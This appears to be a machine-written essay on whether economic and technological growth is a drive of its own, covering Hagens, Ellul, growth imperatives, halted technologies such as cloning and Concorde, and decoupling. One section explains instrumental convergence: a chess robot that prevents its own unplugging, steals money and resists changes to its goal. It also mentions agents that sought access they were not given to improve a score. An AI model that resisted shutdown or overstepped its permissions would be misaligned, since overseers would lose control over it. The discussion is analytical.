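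Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, identify a gap in arguments that AI will permanently disempower people. Handing decisions to AI is not permanent if people keep the right to take them back, have something to replace the AI with, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss must explain why all of these would fail. For example, a hospital that uses AI to schedule operations can return to human schedulers as long as it still employs some.

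Another hope is that AI assistants loyal to their users would help people understand what was happening and agree on a response, but Critch doubts that making everyone more capable would automatically make society healthier. On the lake with two fish farms, a loyal assistant would advise each owner to skip the filter because that is more profitable. The assistants would protect the lake only if they could also negotiate an agreement and check that both farms kept to it. Critch therefore wants more research on how AI systems bargain, and wants the systems to be transparent and visibly fair so that other people can trust them.

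AI might make such agreements much easier to negotiate and monitor. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests and keep up with faster competitors. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn against leaving everything to future AI, because some agreements, such as those to share power, may be possible only while no one knows who will come out ahead.

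## Accounts that treat growth as a drive of its own

Some writers think that economies, technologies or intelligent machines tend to expand regardless of their goals or rivals, so stopping one harmful product does little to curb that tendency. A treaty can restrain rivals and still only redirect growth. After governments agreed to phase out CFCs, for example, manufacturers replaced them partly with gases that warm the climate. Writers who hold this view disagree about what is growing, why it grows and whether anyone could stop it.

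### The economy as a superorganism

Hagens (2020), in *Economics for the future*, describes the world economy as a "superorganism", a word biologists use for ant colonies and other groups that behave like a single animal. What grows is the economy's use of energy and materials, along with the pollution this causes. His argument has five steps:

1. About 11,000 years ago the climate became stable enough for farming. Groups began to organise around *surplus*, meaning whatever they produced beyond their immediate needs.
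2. Surplus supported specialists and large states, which outcompeted other ways of living.
3. Fossil fuels made the surplus enormously larger.
4. People now cooperate in families, companies and nations to earn money, which is a claim on surplus. They spend it on comfort and status, and nearly everything they buy takes energy to make.
5. Banks create money by lending it. This lets people use resources sooner than they otherwise could, and they then need growth to repay the debt.

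The second step rests on what ecologists call the *maximum power principle*, the idea that living systems that capture and use more energy per unit of time generally outcompete those that capture less. An oak with a single leaf would catch very little sunlight, while an oak with far too many leaves would use more energy growing and feeding them than they captured. Successful oaks have a number of leaves between these extremes, which gives them the most useful energy.

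To show how much fossil fuels added, Hagens compares them with human labour. A barrel of oil can do about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of work and a labourer about 0.6 in a day, so a barrel is worth some 2,800 working days, or 11 years. He lowers this to 4.5 years because people turn energy into useful work more efficiently. In 2018 the world used fossil fuels equivalent to 110 billion barrels of oil, which makes

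110 billion × 4.5 ≈ 500 billion workers

There are only about 4 billion real ones.

The expansion can happen without anyone planning it, just as starlings form elaborate flocks because each bird follows a few simple rules about its neighbours. Hagens thinks most people follow simple rules too: cooperate with others to earn a surplus, behave in ways their culture accepts, and spend the surplus on comfort or fun. He concludes that no billionaire, politician or secret group is steering the result.

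He doubts that voters or leaders will choose a smaller economy before they have to. He expects more expensive energy and the limits of debt to shrink it. He wants people to prepare, for example by taxing non-renewable resources and setting upper and lower limits on incomes. He estimates that a 30% fall in American output would return output per person to its 1990s level, so a smaller economy need not mean collapse.

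Hagens's best evidence is that energy use and economic output rose together between 1965 and 2012, with a correlation of 99.4%. But any two quantities that rise steadily will be closely correlated, even if neither affects the other. Over the same period, the energy used per dollar of output fell by more than a quarter, from 11 megajoules to 8. Hagens is right that this did not reduce total energy use, because output grew much faster than efficiency, but the correlation doesn't show whether efficiency could ever grow faster than output.

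Other trends fit the theory badly. Hagens argues that a growing economy needs more consumers and therefore more babies. Yet birth rates in most rich countries have fallen too low to keep their populations steady without immigration, and governments that pay people to have children have had little success in raising them. People in rich countries also work shorter hours than they did a century ago, although longer hours would have produced more. If the economy had "survival instincts that override the individual humans", neither birth rates nor working hours should have fallen this way.

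The physicist Tom Murphy gives a simpler version in *The Ride of Our Lives*, a blog post inspired by an episode of Hagens's podcast. His version needs only competition between groups, without a superorganism. Any invention that gives its users a short-term advantage becomes compulsory, because groups that refuse it lose to groups that accept it. Murphy thinks this happened with fire, farming and fossil fuels, and compares humanity to children on a fairground ride whose steering wheel doesn't control anything. He still hopes that people who understand the process can learn to steer.

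### Autonomous technology

In the French sociologist Jacques Ellul's account, *technique* is what grows. He defined it as all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people have arrived at rationally and that are as efficient as possible at a given stage of development (P2P Foundation's *Technological Society*). Technique includes machines, but also sales scripts and systems for timing factory workers.

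Ellul's *The Technological System* lists "automatism" and "self-augmentation" among the characteristics of technical progress. Progress is automatic when people treat the most efficient method as the only sensible choice, so that there is nothing left to decide. It augments itself because one technique creates problems that people need another technique to solve. Suppose cars fill a city's streets, and engineers respond by timing the traffic lights with computers. Driving becomes easier, more people drive, and the engineers need a better system, without anyone having to reconsider the use of cars.

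Calling technology autonomous therefore means that people still make every decision but keep making it on grounds of efficiency. According to EBSCO, Ellul saw this devotion to efficiency in both capitalist and socialist societies. This gives his account an advantage over explanations that rely on markets, since Soviet planners ruined the Aral Sea without them. But the Aral Sea doesn't fit his account well either, because the planners wasted so much of the water.

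*From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, by Hanks and Hanks, explains that Ellul also developed a thesis of "technological bluff", which is roughly that people exaggerate what technology will do for them and overlook its costs. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that technology advances by itself, since a process that nobody could stop would not need so much advertising. Ellul's remedy was an ethic in which people choose not to do some of the things they can do.

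The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and described some of its mechanisms more concretely. In *technological drift*, many people make changes whose combined results nobody intended. The *technological imperative* is the need to rearrange a technology's surroundings so that it can work, as cars need roads, petrol stations and traffic police. In *reverse adaptation*, people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have (Mars Hill Audio). For instance, a school that buys software for marking multiple-choice tests may come to teach whatever those tests can measure.

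In most versions of Goodhart's law, people still want the original goal, but the measure is a poor guide to it. Winner's reverse adaptation is harder to correct because after a few years the teachers may no longer think anything is missing. He suggested temporarily disconnecting parts of a technical system to find out how much people depend on it and whether they want it back. This would work for a school's software but is hardly practical for a power grid.

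### The comparison with cancer

Critics of growth often compare it to cancer, because a tumour also expands at the expense of the body that feeds it. The comparison can be turned into an argument about superintelligent AI, starting with a hypothetical colony of single cells, before animals existed, in which a cell could remove the limits on its size, appetite and lifespan. Such a cell would eat its neighbours and multiply. Cells that preferred to keep their limits would fear that others would remove theirs, so the colony would be in a multipolar trap. A far-sighted cell might have predicted that giant cells would take over.

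Cells achieved more by cooperating. They formed bodies in which they divide only when needed and destroy themselves when damaged. Bodies made of trillions of ordinary cells eventually did things that no single cell could do at any size, such as flying to the Moon. By analogy, people might gain more by improving their institutions than by building a machine that outgrows them.

On this view, an organisation larger than the thing that grows could check its growth. But bodies evolved their defences against cancer over hundreds of millions of years, as animals that failed to suppress tumours left fewer descendants. There is only one world economy, so no better-organised rival would replace it if it failed. The body's defences are also far from perfect, since about one person in five develops cancer. The analogy shows that cooperation can beat unlimited growth, but gives little reason to expect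 this to happen in the economy in time.

Dave Rollo, who works for a group that campaigns for an economy of stable size, connects AI to economic growth more directly in Resilience's *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI* (2026). He argues that modern societies pursue growth as an end in itself, and that AI is the most reckless result. Companies want machines that can replace human labour because the returns would be enormous. He also mentions the hope that resource shortages will stop some of the most extreme projects.

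Pursuing those returns is ordinary profit-seeking, and the other cause he mentions is an arms race between countries. Neither requires a mania for growth. Rollo also dates the growth imperative to the middle of the twentieth century, whereas Hagens traces it back to the first farms. If governments adopted growth as a goal within living memory, they can presumably drop it, but a habit as old as farming would be much harder to break. Leaded petrol is weak evidence for an older cause, since General Motors began selling it decades before governments made economic growth a central goal.

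### Expansion as a means to almost any goal

In AI research, the best-known version of the idea does not treat growth as a purpose at all. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot would have reasons to do several things that its designers never asked for:

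- prevent people from unplugging it, since it cannot win games while it is off
- acquire computing power and money, by theft if necessary, since both would help it to win
- redesign itself to use its resources better
- resist anyone who tries to make it play draughts as well, since it would then play less chess.

A rough calculation shows how strong such reasons can be. Suppose the robot wins 1,000 games a year, and there is a 10% chance that its owners will switch it off at the end of each year. On average, it would run for ten years and win 10,000 games. If spending one month of each year guarding its plug cut that chance to 5%, it would run for twenty years on average and win about 917 games a year, or more than 18,000 in total. A robot that had to win only 100 games would gain almost nothing by guarding the plug.

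Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the general principle *instrumental convergence*. Some intermediate goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. For example, most people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, and people would not normally call this a drive.

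An AI with a modest goal may still keep seeking resources. Bostrom imagines one that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to recount them and check the count, because each check makes success slightly more certain. It would stop only if using resources had some downside for it or if it had something better to do. A few goals do restrain growth. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of using as few resources as possible. Omohundro proposes building cooperative goals into AI systems and backing them up with laws and enforcement, as societies do with people.

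In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the earlier arguments as intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical, and set out to formalize them mathematically. Evidence from real systems is still limited. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents sought access they had not been given in order to get a better score. This fits the theory but falls well short of unlimited expansion.

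Bostrom expects unlimited expansion mainly from an agent without serious rivals. An agent that faces others of similar power may find that they have already taken everything worth having, or that expanding would use more resources than it brings in. Competition may therefore hold an agent back, whereas in Murphy's account it makes groups expand. This places Bostrom's argument with the explanation based on incomplete objectives. The chess robot robs banks, and the farmer who looks only at yield uses up the soil, because nothing in their objectives counts against doing so.

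### Those who welcome the drive

Some people agree that growth has a momentum of its own and welcome it. The British philosopher Nick Land has argued since the 1990s that capitalism and technology form a single, self-reinforcing process that keeps accelerating. He thinks nothing can restrain this process for long. In his view, people are material for it and will eventually become unnecessary to it. Omohundro treats becoming more intelligent and powerful as a means to other goals. Land replies that every goal in nature began as a means to survival, so the growth of intelligence is the only goal that can last.

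Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, is more optimistic. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argued that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that use more of that energy. On this view, life and civilisation continue this natural trend, and people should help it along. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen similarly argued that societies, like sharks, must grow or die. Most people in the movement expect humans to benefit from growth. They think it would be dangerous for growth to stop, and see heavy regulation as the main thing that could stop it.

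Verdon starts from an idea close to the maximum power principle, from which Hagens draws the opposite moral. The principle can't show which of them is right, because a tendency in nature is not a reason to encourage it. A forest fire uses up energy much faster than a growing forest, but few people would prefer the fire. Accelerationists have better arguments when they point to what growth has done for health and poverty, but those benefits would be reasons to support growth whether or not it is a drive of its own. Campaigning for growth also makes sense only if people can affect the outcome, which they could not do if growth were as unstoppable as Land believes.

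### What forces firms and states to grow

Whether anyone has to grow is partly an economic question. Richters and Siemoneit (2017), in *Fear of stagnation?*, reviewed the many theories of why economies might be unable to stop. They define a *growth imperative* as outside conditions that make it necessary for a person, firm or state to increase its economic efforts to avoid "existential consequences", such as being unable to cover its costs. Pressure that falls short of this is only a growth driver. They sorted the proposed causes into five groups:

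| Proposed cause | Why it might force growth | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Interest-bearing money | Debts grow with interest | Not enough by itself |
| Profit and competition | Owners want profit, and rivals overtake firms that stand still | Not enough by itself |
| Innovation that uses resources | Machines and cheap energy replace labour, and firms that do not invest fail | An imperative for firms |
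| The need for jobs | Unemployment cuts tax revenue and raises spending | An imperative for states, caused largely by innovation |
| Personal ambition | People want status and wealth | A strong driver but not an imperative |

The argument about money is that borrowers must repay more than they borrowed, so the economy has to grow to supply the difference. Suppose a village bank has lent $1,000 at 5% interest, and the villagers pay it $50 a year. If the bank's owners spend the $50 in the village shops, the villagers can earn it back to make the next year's payment, and the debt can stay at $1,000 indefinitely. If the owners instead save the interest and lend it out again, the debt reaches about $1,630 after ten years and $11,500 after fifty. The debt keeps growing only if the owners keep saving the interest, and charging interest doesn't require them to do that.

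A second argument is that banks have to keep part of their interest as a reserve. Richters and Siemoneit reply that a bank needs a larger reserve only if its loans are growing, so the models behind this argument assume the growth they are meant to explain. This weakens Hagens's account, which lists unpaid interest among the things that intensify growth. The abstract of *Is there a monetary growth imperative?* is more cautious, beginning "We do not know" and warning against simple answers.

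Profit does not require growth either. The economist Philip Lawn described the law of survival as "profit or die", not "grow or die". A baker might earn $50,000 a year after the bakery's costs, live on all of it and keep the shop the same size for a lifetime. In a textbook market with perfect competition, this accounting profit is just enough to reward the baker's time and money, so other bakers with the same ovens cannot undercut the price for long.

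In a 2003 simulation, Gordon and Rosenthal gave firms profits that varied randomly from year to year, and all the firms that chose not to grow eventually went bankrupt. A firm with a fixed reserve will sooner or later have a run of bad years long enough to exhaust it, while a growing firm can build up a larger reserve. But the simulation assumed that owners always withdrew and invested the same shares of the profits, and Richters and Siemoneit point out that real owners can take out less in a bad year.

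Innovation changes the situation because the other bakers no longer have the same ovens. Hagens's figures for dairy farming show how this works. Milking a cow by hand takes 120 hours a year. With semi-automatic machines it takes 27 hours and 1,100 kilowatt-hours of electricity. If labour costs $5 an hour and electricity 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, the yearly cost per cow is

by hand: 120 × $5 = $600

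by machine: 27 × $5 + 1,100 × $0.05 = $190

The machine itself costs extra. Suppose that, with its cost included, competition brings the price of milking a cow down to $250 a year. A farmer who still milks by hand then earns about $2 an hour, and has to buy a machine or give up. Farmers who buy one also have a reason to keep more cows, since each additional cow helps pay for it.

Governments promote growth because, without it, rising productivity reduces the work available, and the state then collects less tax and spends more on benefits. Producing the same amount of milk now takes less than a quarter of the labour, so the other milkers need jobs elsewhere. Across a whole economy, if output per hour rises by 2% a year and total output stays the same, the work available falls by 18% in ten years. Shorter working hours could share out the remaining work, although Richters and Siemoneit doubt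 that this would be enough.

In *Growth imperatives* (2019), the published version of the review, Richters and Siemoneit extend the trap to households. A person may need a car or a phone to find and keep a job once employers assume everyone has one. They also argue that machines running on cheap resources undermine the idea that people earn what they deserve, because part of the owner's income comes from the fuel rather than talent or effort.

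Competition, together with a steady supply of new machines and cheap energy, can explain most of what Hagens and Murphy describe apart from personal ambition, which leaves much less for a separate drive to explain. Competition also covers rivalry between states. Richters and Siemoneit quote Khrushchev's 1958 description of growth in production as a "battering ram" against capitalism. Western governments, meanwhile, worried about keeping up with the Soviet Union.

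This explanation shows why each firm must keep investing, but not why the whole economy must expand. Stock traders all had to buy faster cables, even though the total money they were competing for stayed about the same. In dairy farming, too, some farms could grow while others closed and total milk production stayed constant. The argument extends from firms to the whole economy through the need for jobs. Richters and Siemoneit acknowledge that this need must also be explained, since a society could distribute income in other ways.

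They propose limiting the use of natural resources, for example with taxes or a fixed number of permits, and perhaps sharing the proceeds among citizens. Replacing labour with energy would then be less profitable, and they think a market economy could settle at a constant size. Hagens also wants to tax resources but doubts that people will choose to limit growth in time. A country that acted alone would raise its own firms' costs but not those of their foreign rivals, so a limit on resources would probably need something like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

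### Does a "drive" explain anything?

Explaining growth by a drive to grow may only restate that growth happens. In a play by Molière, a student doctor similarly explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "sleep-inducing power", which describes the effect in other words. The growth drive also fits either outcome, because rising output is taken to show that the superorganism is growing, and falling output that it has reached a limit. The economist Joseph Schumpeter made a related complaint that Karl Marx never properly established the compulsion to accumulate on which his theory depended.

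The best reply is that some drives do explain things. Hunger explains why an animal eats because a biologist can find out how long the animal has gone without food, predict how hard it will search, and reduce the searching by feeding it. Omohundro's definition meets this standard because it describes a tendency that is present unless something counteracts it, so counteracting the tendency should make it disappear. Ellul's account may meet the standard too. According to *In and Out of Control*, he gave a naturalistic account of the conditions under which technique displaces other values, so researchers could look for those conditions and check whether values change as predicted.

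Janischewski, Bohnenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Defining growth dependence*, show how to make claims about dependence on growth precise. They call a system growth-dependent if it cannot keep working well enough with little or no growth, even if nobody is ruined. They ask researchers to specify the system, what they mean by growth, the unit in which they measure it, and which function of the system depends on it. "Society is addicted to growth" could then become "this pension fund cannot pay the pensions it has promised if GDP stays flat for ten years", which an accountant could check.

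Hagens also makes some testable predictions. He doubts that the world economy can grow while carbon emissions fall. If emissions fell for ten years while output rose, he would be wrong about something important. People have also halted some profitable technologies, which would be surprising if nobody could steer the economy at all.

A constant drive for growth cannot by itself explain why average incomes began to rise quickly only in the last few centuries. They rose very little for most of the 11,000 years since farming began, although people had surpluses, rulers and a taste for status throughout. Hagens would answer that fossil fuels were missing, and he may be right. But in that case, cheap energy and the machines that use it explain the timing, and the drive explains only why people took the opportunity.

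If an economy kept growing after it no longer had rivals, debts or a need for jobs, even though most of its people wanted it to stop, that would be good evidence of an independent drive to grow. Such a case would be hard to find, because nearly every modern economy has all three of these pressures.

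## Technologies that were slowed or stopped, and which account they favour

People have slowed or abandoned several technologies that worked. These cases help to test the three explanations, because each explanation predicts a different result when people change one part of the system:

| What people change | If the objective is the cause | If competition is the cause | If growth is a drive |
|---|---|---|---|
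| They adopt a better measure but leave rivals free | Harm falls | Those who use the new measure lose, and harm returns | Harm returns or moves elsewhere |
| They bind all rivals but keep the old measure | Harm continues | Harm falls | Harm returns or moves elsewhere |

When Facebook stopped counting angry-face reactions, misinformation fell and users stayed just as active, as the objective account predicts. The Montreal Protocol restricted rival manufacturers and nearly ended the use of CFCs, although they partly switched to gases that warm the climate.

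Few policies test the accounts this cleanly. A pollution fine, for example, changes what each firm counts as a cost and binds its rivals at the same time. Also, a halted technology is informative only if someone had a strong reason to continue it.

### Human cloning

Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so trying the same method on people would have been reckless. Most countries condemned and banned human reproductive cloning. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks the restriction has held simply because very few people want the technology. There is demand for cloned pets and farm animals, and companies sell them.

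People have probably lost little because of the bans. Without them, some infertile people might have had a genetically related child, but most have other ways to become parents. Firms and countries therefore had little reason to race, so the case does little to help us choose between the explanations.

Thirty years without a human clone does not refute the idea that technology is unstoppable either. Sandberg discusses a version of this idea, Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, unless research effectively stops. The conjecture has no deadline, so it allows for long delays.

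### Heritable gene editing

More people might want to edit an embryo's genes, which changes the DNA the child will pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to protect them from HIV. Doctors could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his children, so the twins had little to gain from the editing.

China changed its law, and He spent three years in prison. Foong (2025), in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, reports that he has since returned to gene editing research without government support. In March 2019, scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium (Yeager, *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing*). By 2021, 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted it, according to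 the Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021).

Law has done more here than in cloning, since at least one scientist was willing to go ahead. But demand for medical use is also weak. Suppose both parents carry one copy of a faulty gene that causes disease only in people with two copies. Each embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting the disease. If a clinic creates five embryos, the chance that all of them have it is

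(1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.1%

Clinics can nearly always choose a healthy embryo without editing any, so editing would mainly help the rare couples who cannot produce one. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) argue for waiting at least ten years because there is a lack of medical need, safety is unproven, and ethical questions are unresolved.

A better test of the restrictions is now under way. Three American startups were considering embryo editing in 2025, though one, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, according to Undark (2026). ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) reaffirms a call by three scientific and industry bodies for a ten-year moratorium. *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, 2026) welcomes new laboratory work on a more precise method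 but supports a temporary moratorium on using it to make babies. If editing became safe and parents wanted it for taller or cleverer children, clinics in permissive countries could draw customers from strict ones. National bans that survived that pressure would count against the competition account.

### Supersonic passenger flight

In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to build a supersonic airliner, as did Britain and France jointly. Congress stopped funding the American project in 1971, while the other two continued. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months. The British and French Concorde flew commercially from 1976 to 2003.

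Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but only the state-owned British and French airlines bought any. Concorde burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. Public opposition to noise also hurt sales, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land. But Pan Am and TWA had given up their options a few months before the ban took effect, and the ban still allowed supersonic flights over the ocean. Cost therefore seems to have mattered most, though airlines could anticipate the ban.

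Without supersonic airliners, travellers who could have afforded the fare spent about four hours longer on each Atlantic crossing. That loss has to be weighed against the noise and fuel use that a large supersonic fleet would have added.

Competition helped to stop supersonic airliners, because airlines competed mainly on price. The American withdrawal also shows that governments can leave a race without an agreement when winning is worth less than it costs. Air travel kept expanding in slower planes, which fits the growth-drive account, but ordinary demand for cheap travel explains that equally well. Supersonic flight may return, because President Trump ordered regulators in June 2025 to lift the overland ban.

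### Nuclear power

American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Orders had almost stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which many people blame for the decline. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* notes that costs were already rising rapidly, and that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

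Weak demand was a large part of the problem. Suppose a utility orders a plant that takes 12 years to build, and expects electricity demand to grow by 7% a year, reaching 2.25 times its present level by the time the plant is finished. If demand grows by only 2.5% a year, it will reach 1.34 times its present level, and the utility will not need most of the new capacity. By the end of September 1974 utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Weak demand hurt reactors most because they took so long to build and cost so much before they earned anything.

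Regulation and public opposition added to the cost of reactors and could stop them from being built. Time reports that the price of a reactor more than doubled, partly because of inflation and tighter regulation, and that safety and environmental concerns helped lengthen construction from about seven years to twelve. According to Power Magazine, Wisconsin regulators refused to approve a reactor in 1974 because of public opposition and slow growth in demand, and told the company to study a coal plant instead.

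None of this made a slowdown inevitable. France built most of its reactors in roughly the fifteen years after the 1973 oil crisis, with strong state support, and now gets about two thirds of its electricity from them.

Giving up nuclear power probably caused many deaths, because coal smoke kills people. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a US National Research Council study, which found that replacing America's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. The AI Impacts case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that some countries lose thousands or tens of thousands of lives a year, as well as billions of dollars, by resisting nuclear power.

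Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports a much larger estimate. Economists calculated that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to 389 fewer nuclear plants worldwide, and that people in democracies lost 318 million years of life as a result. They assumed that construction would otherwise have followed its earlier trend. They attribute 141 million of the lost years to the United States, where plant orders had stopped seven years before Chernobyl, so the total probably overstates the disaster's effect.

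The move to coal fits the objective account. Regulators held reactors to strict standards for radiation and accidents, while coal plants caused more deaths, which nobody could trace to a particular chimney. The growth-drive account also predicts this move, since people who cannot build one kind of power station will build another. But measuring the neglected harm later helped to reduce it substantially. Under emission limits, American power stations have cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by more than 90% since 1990 while producing more electricity, partly by switching from coal to natural gas.

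Demand for electricity has revived interest in nuclear power. Technology firms are among its main backers because they need electricity for data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). It warns that communities near the plants will resist if they carry the risks and get little of the benefit.

### The argument from precedent

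In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace relies on such cases to argue that people could slow AI down too. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, including nuclear power, gene editing and geoengineering. In one example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

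Grace adds that economic incentives are often weaker than they look. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Restraint also doesn't always require a treaty. Countries with very different cultures have adopted similar rules on human gene editing without explicit coordination, even though editing might have given them an advantage.

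Grace also questions whether developers of dangerous AI are in an ordinary arms race. In one of Grace's simple models, two players each have 10 units of wealth, and building AI costs 1. A player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. But if anyone builds, there is a probability p that both lose everything. A player whose rival stays out can expect to gain

10(1 − p) − 10p − 1 = 9 − 20p

by building, which is worthwhile only if p is below 45%. If the rival builds anyway, building gives −1 − 10p and staying out gives −10, so building is better until p reaches 90%. Grace uses a p of 50%, where each player does best by copying the other.

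The model treats destruction as no worse than losing to a rival. Making it ten times as bad changes the results:

| How bad destruction is | Build whatever the rival does | Copy the rival | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as losing | p below 45% | 45% to 90% | Above 90% |
| Ten times as bad | p below 8% | 8% to 90% | Above 90% |

In the middle range, unlike in the fish farm case, an agreement to stop can hold without fines, because neither player wants to break it while the other keeps it. But a player who expects the rival to build should still build, however terrible destruction would be, because in the model a second builder adds no danger. Grace calls such models flawed and uses them mainly to show that racing is not obviously the best choice.

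The main reply to the argument from precedent is that few of these technologies offered a decisive advantage. A country without Concorde had slower flights, and one without new reactors burned more coal, but neither risked losing a war as a result. Gene editing might make a country more competitive, as Grace says, but only after the edited children had grown up.

Weapons are a harder test. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them, despite the danger to both. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have restrained many other countries, and Sandberg attributes this to political pressure and the difficulty of getting materials and key components. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. That treaty has no inspectors, unlike the one on chemical weapons.

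Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply out of sight, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved. Advanced AI is a mixed case by these criteria. Training the largest models takes huge data centres, which inspectors could find, but many companies and governments want the results, and a finished model is easy to copy. The precedents are good evidence that profitable technologies can sometimes be stopped, but much weaker evidence that rivals would give up one they expected to determine who holds power.

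### Can economies grow while emissions fall?

Halting one product might not slow the whole economy's growth, so the growth-drive account needs a broader test. One is whether *decoupling* occurs, which is when emissions or energy use grow more slowly than the economy. In *absolute* decoupling, they fall while the economy grows. Hagens doubts that the world as a whole can achieve absolute decoupling for carbon emissions.

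Between 2016 and 2025, 40 economies grew while significantly cutting their carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, compared with 22 in the decade to 2015, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon dioxide emissions* (2026). These 40 produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions. ECIU's *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), which allows for the possibility that countries cut emissions at home by importing goods from dirtier factories abroad, counts 43 countries between 2015 and 2023, up from 32 in the previous decade.

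Global emissions, including those from deforestation, still grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, but Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes this largely to the Iran conflict, which disrupted oil supplies. Solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. Hagens's prediction therefore still holds globally, although dozens of countries are now cutting their emissions while their economies grow.

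Speed is a separate problem. Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is green growth happening?*, found that 11 of 36 high-income countries achieved absolute decoupling between 2013 and 2019, after allowing for trade. Their emissions fell by an average of 1.6% a year. If emissions fall by a fraction r each year, the time needed to cut them by 95% is roughly

years ≈ 3 ÷ r

The fastest of the 11, at 4% a year, would need about 75 years, and the slowest, at 0.8% a year, would need about 375 years. Vogel and Hickel put the average at 223 years.

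Economic growth accounts for part of this delay. In the United Kingdom, emissions per unit of output fell by 5.3% a year, but total emissions fell by only 3.1% a year because output grew. At those rates, a 95% cut would take about 57 years without growth and about 97 years with it. This assumes that cleaner technology would spread just as fast without growth.

Vogel and Hickel conclude that rich countries must reduce demand as well as improve technology. They calculate that the 11 countries would have needed to cut emissions by an average of 30% a year by 2025 to have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, assuming everyone in the world gets an equal share of the remaining emissions. The COVID-19 pandemic cut global fossil emissions by only 5.7% in 2020, so ending growth would not have brought that target within reach either. Their figures show that countries started cutting emissions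 far too late, but not that growth was the main reason.

### Do efficiency gains cancel themselves out?

The evidence on energy fits Hagens's account better. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reports that the world economy grew by 3.1% a year between 1971 and 2018, and energy use by 2.0%. At those rates, the economy grew about 4.2-fold over the period and energy use about 2.5-fold. A few countries, such as the United Kingdom and Denmark, cut their energy use for a time while their economies grew, partly by moving factories abroad.

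One reason energy use keeps rising may be the *rebound effect*, in which people respond to an efficiency gain by using more energy:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ potential saving)

Suppose a better boiler could save a household 100 units of gas. The family heats more rooms, which uses 20 units, and spends the money it saves on goods that take another 30 units of energy to make. The actual saving is 50 units, so the rebound is 50%. If the rebound were above 100%, the better boiler would increase total energy use.

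Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies and concluded that economy-wide rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2022), in *Do energy efficiency improvements reduce energy use?*, estimated a rebound of 78% to 101% after two years in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. They inferred efficiency gains from sudden falls in energy use that prices, output and other economic data could not explain. Anything else that briefly lowered energy use could look like an efficiency gain followed by a rebound, so their estimates may be too high.

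Even a complete rebound would not prove that the economy has a drive to grow, because people buy more of most things when they become cheaper. A tax that kept heating from getting cheaper would remove much of the reason to heat more rooms. Berner and colleagues therefore recommend tackling carbon emissions directly instead of relying on efficiency.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Explanation | Remedy | Where the remedy would fail |
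|---|---|---|
| Incomplete objective | Better measures, and liability for harm | Where careful firms lose to rivals whom the rules do not reach |
| Competition | Agreements that bind all rivals | Where each would do the same harm without rivals |
| Growth drive | Limits on total scale | Where the harm depends on the product more than on the amount |

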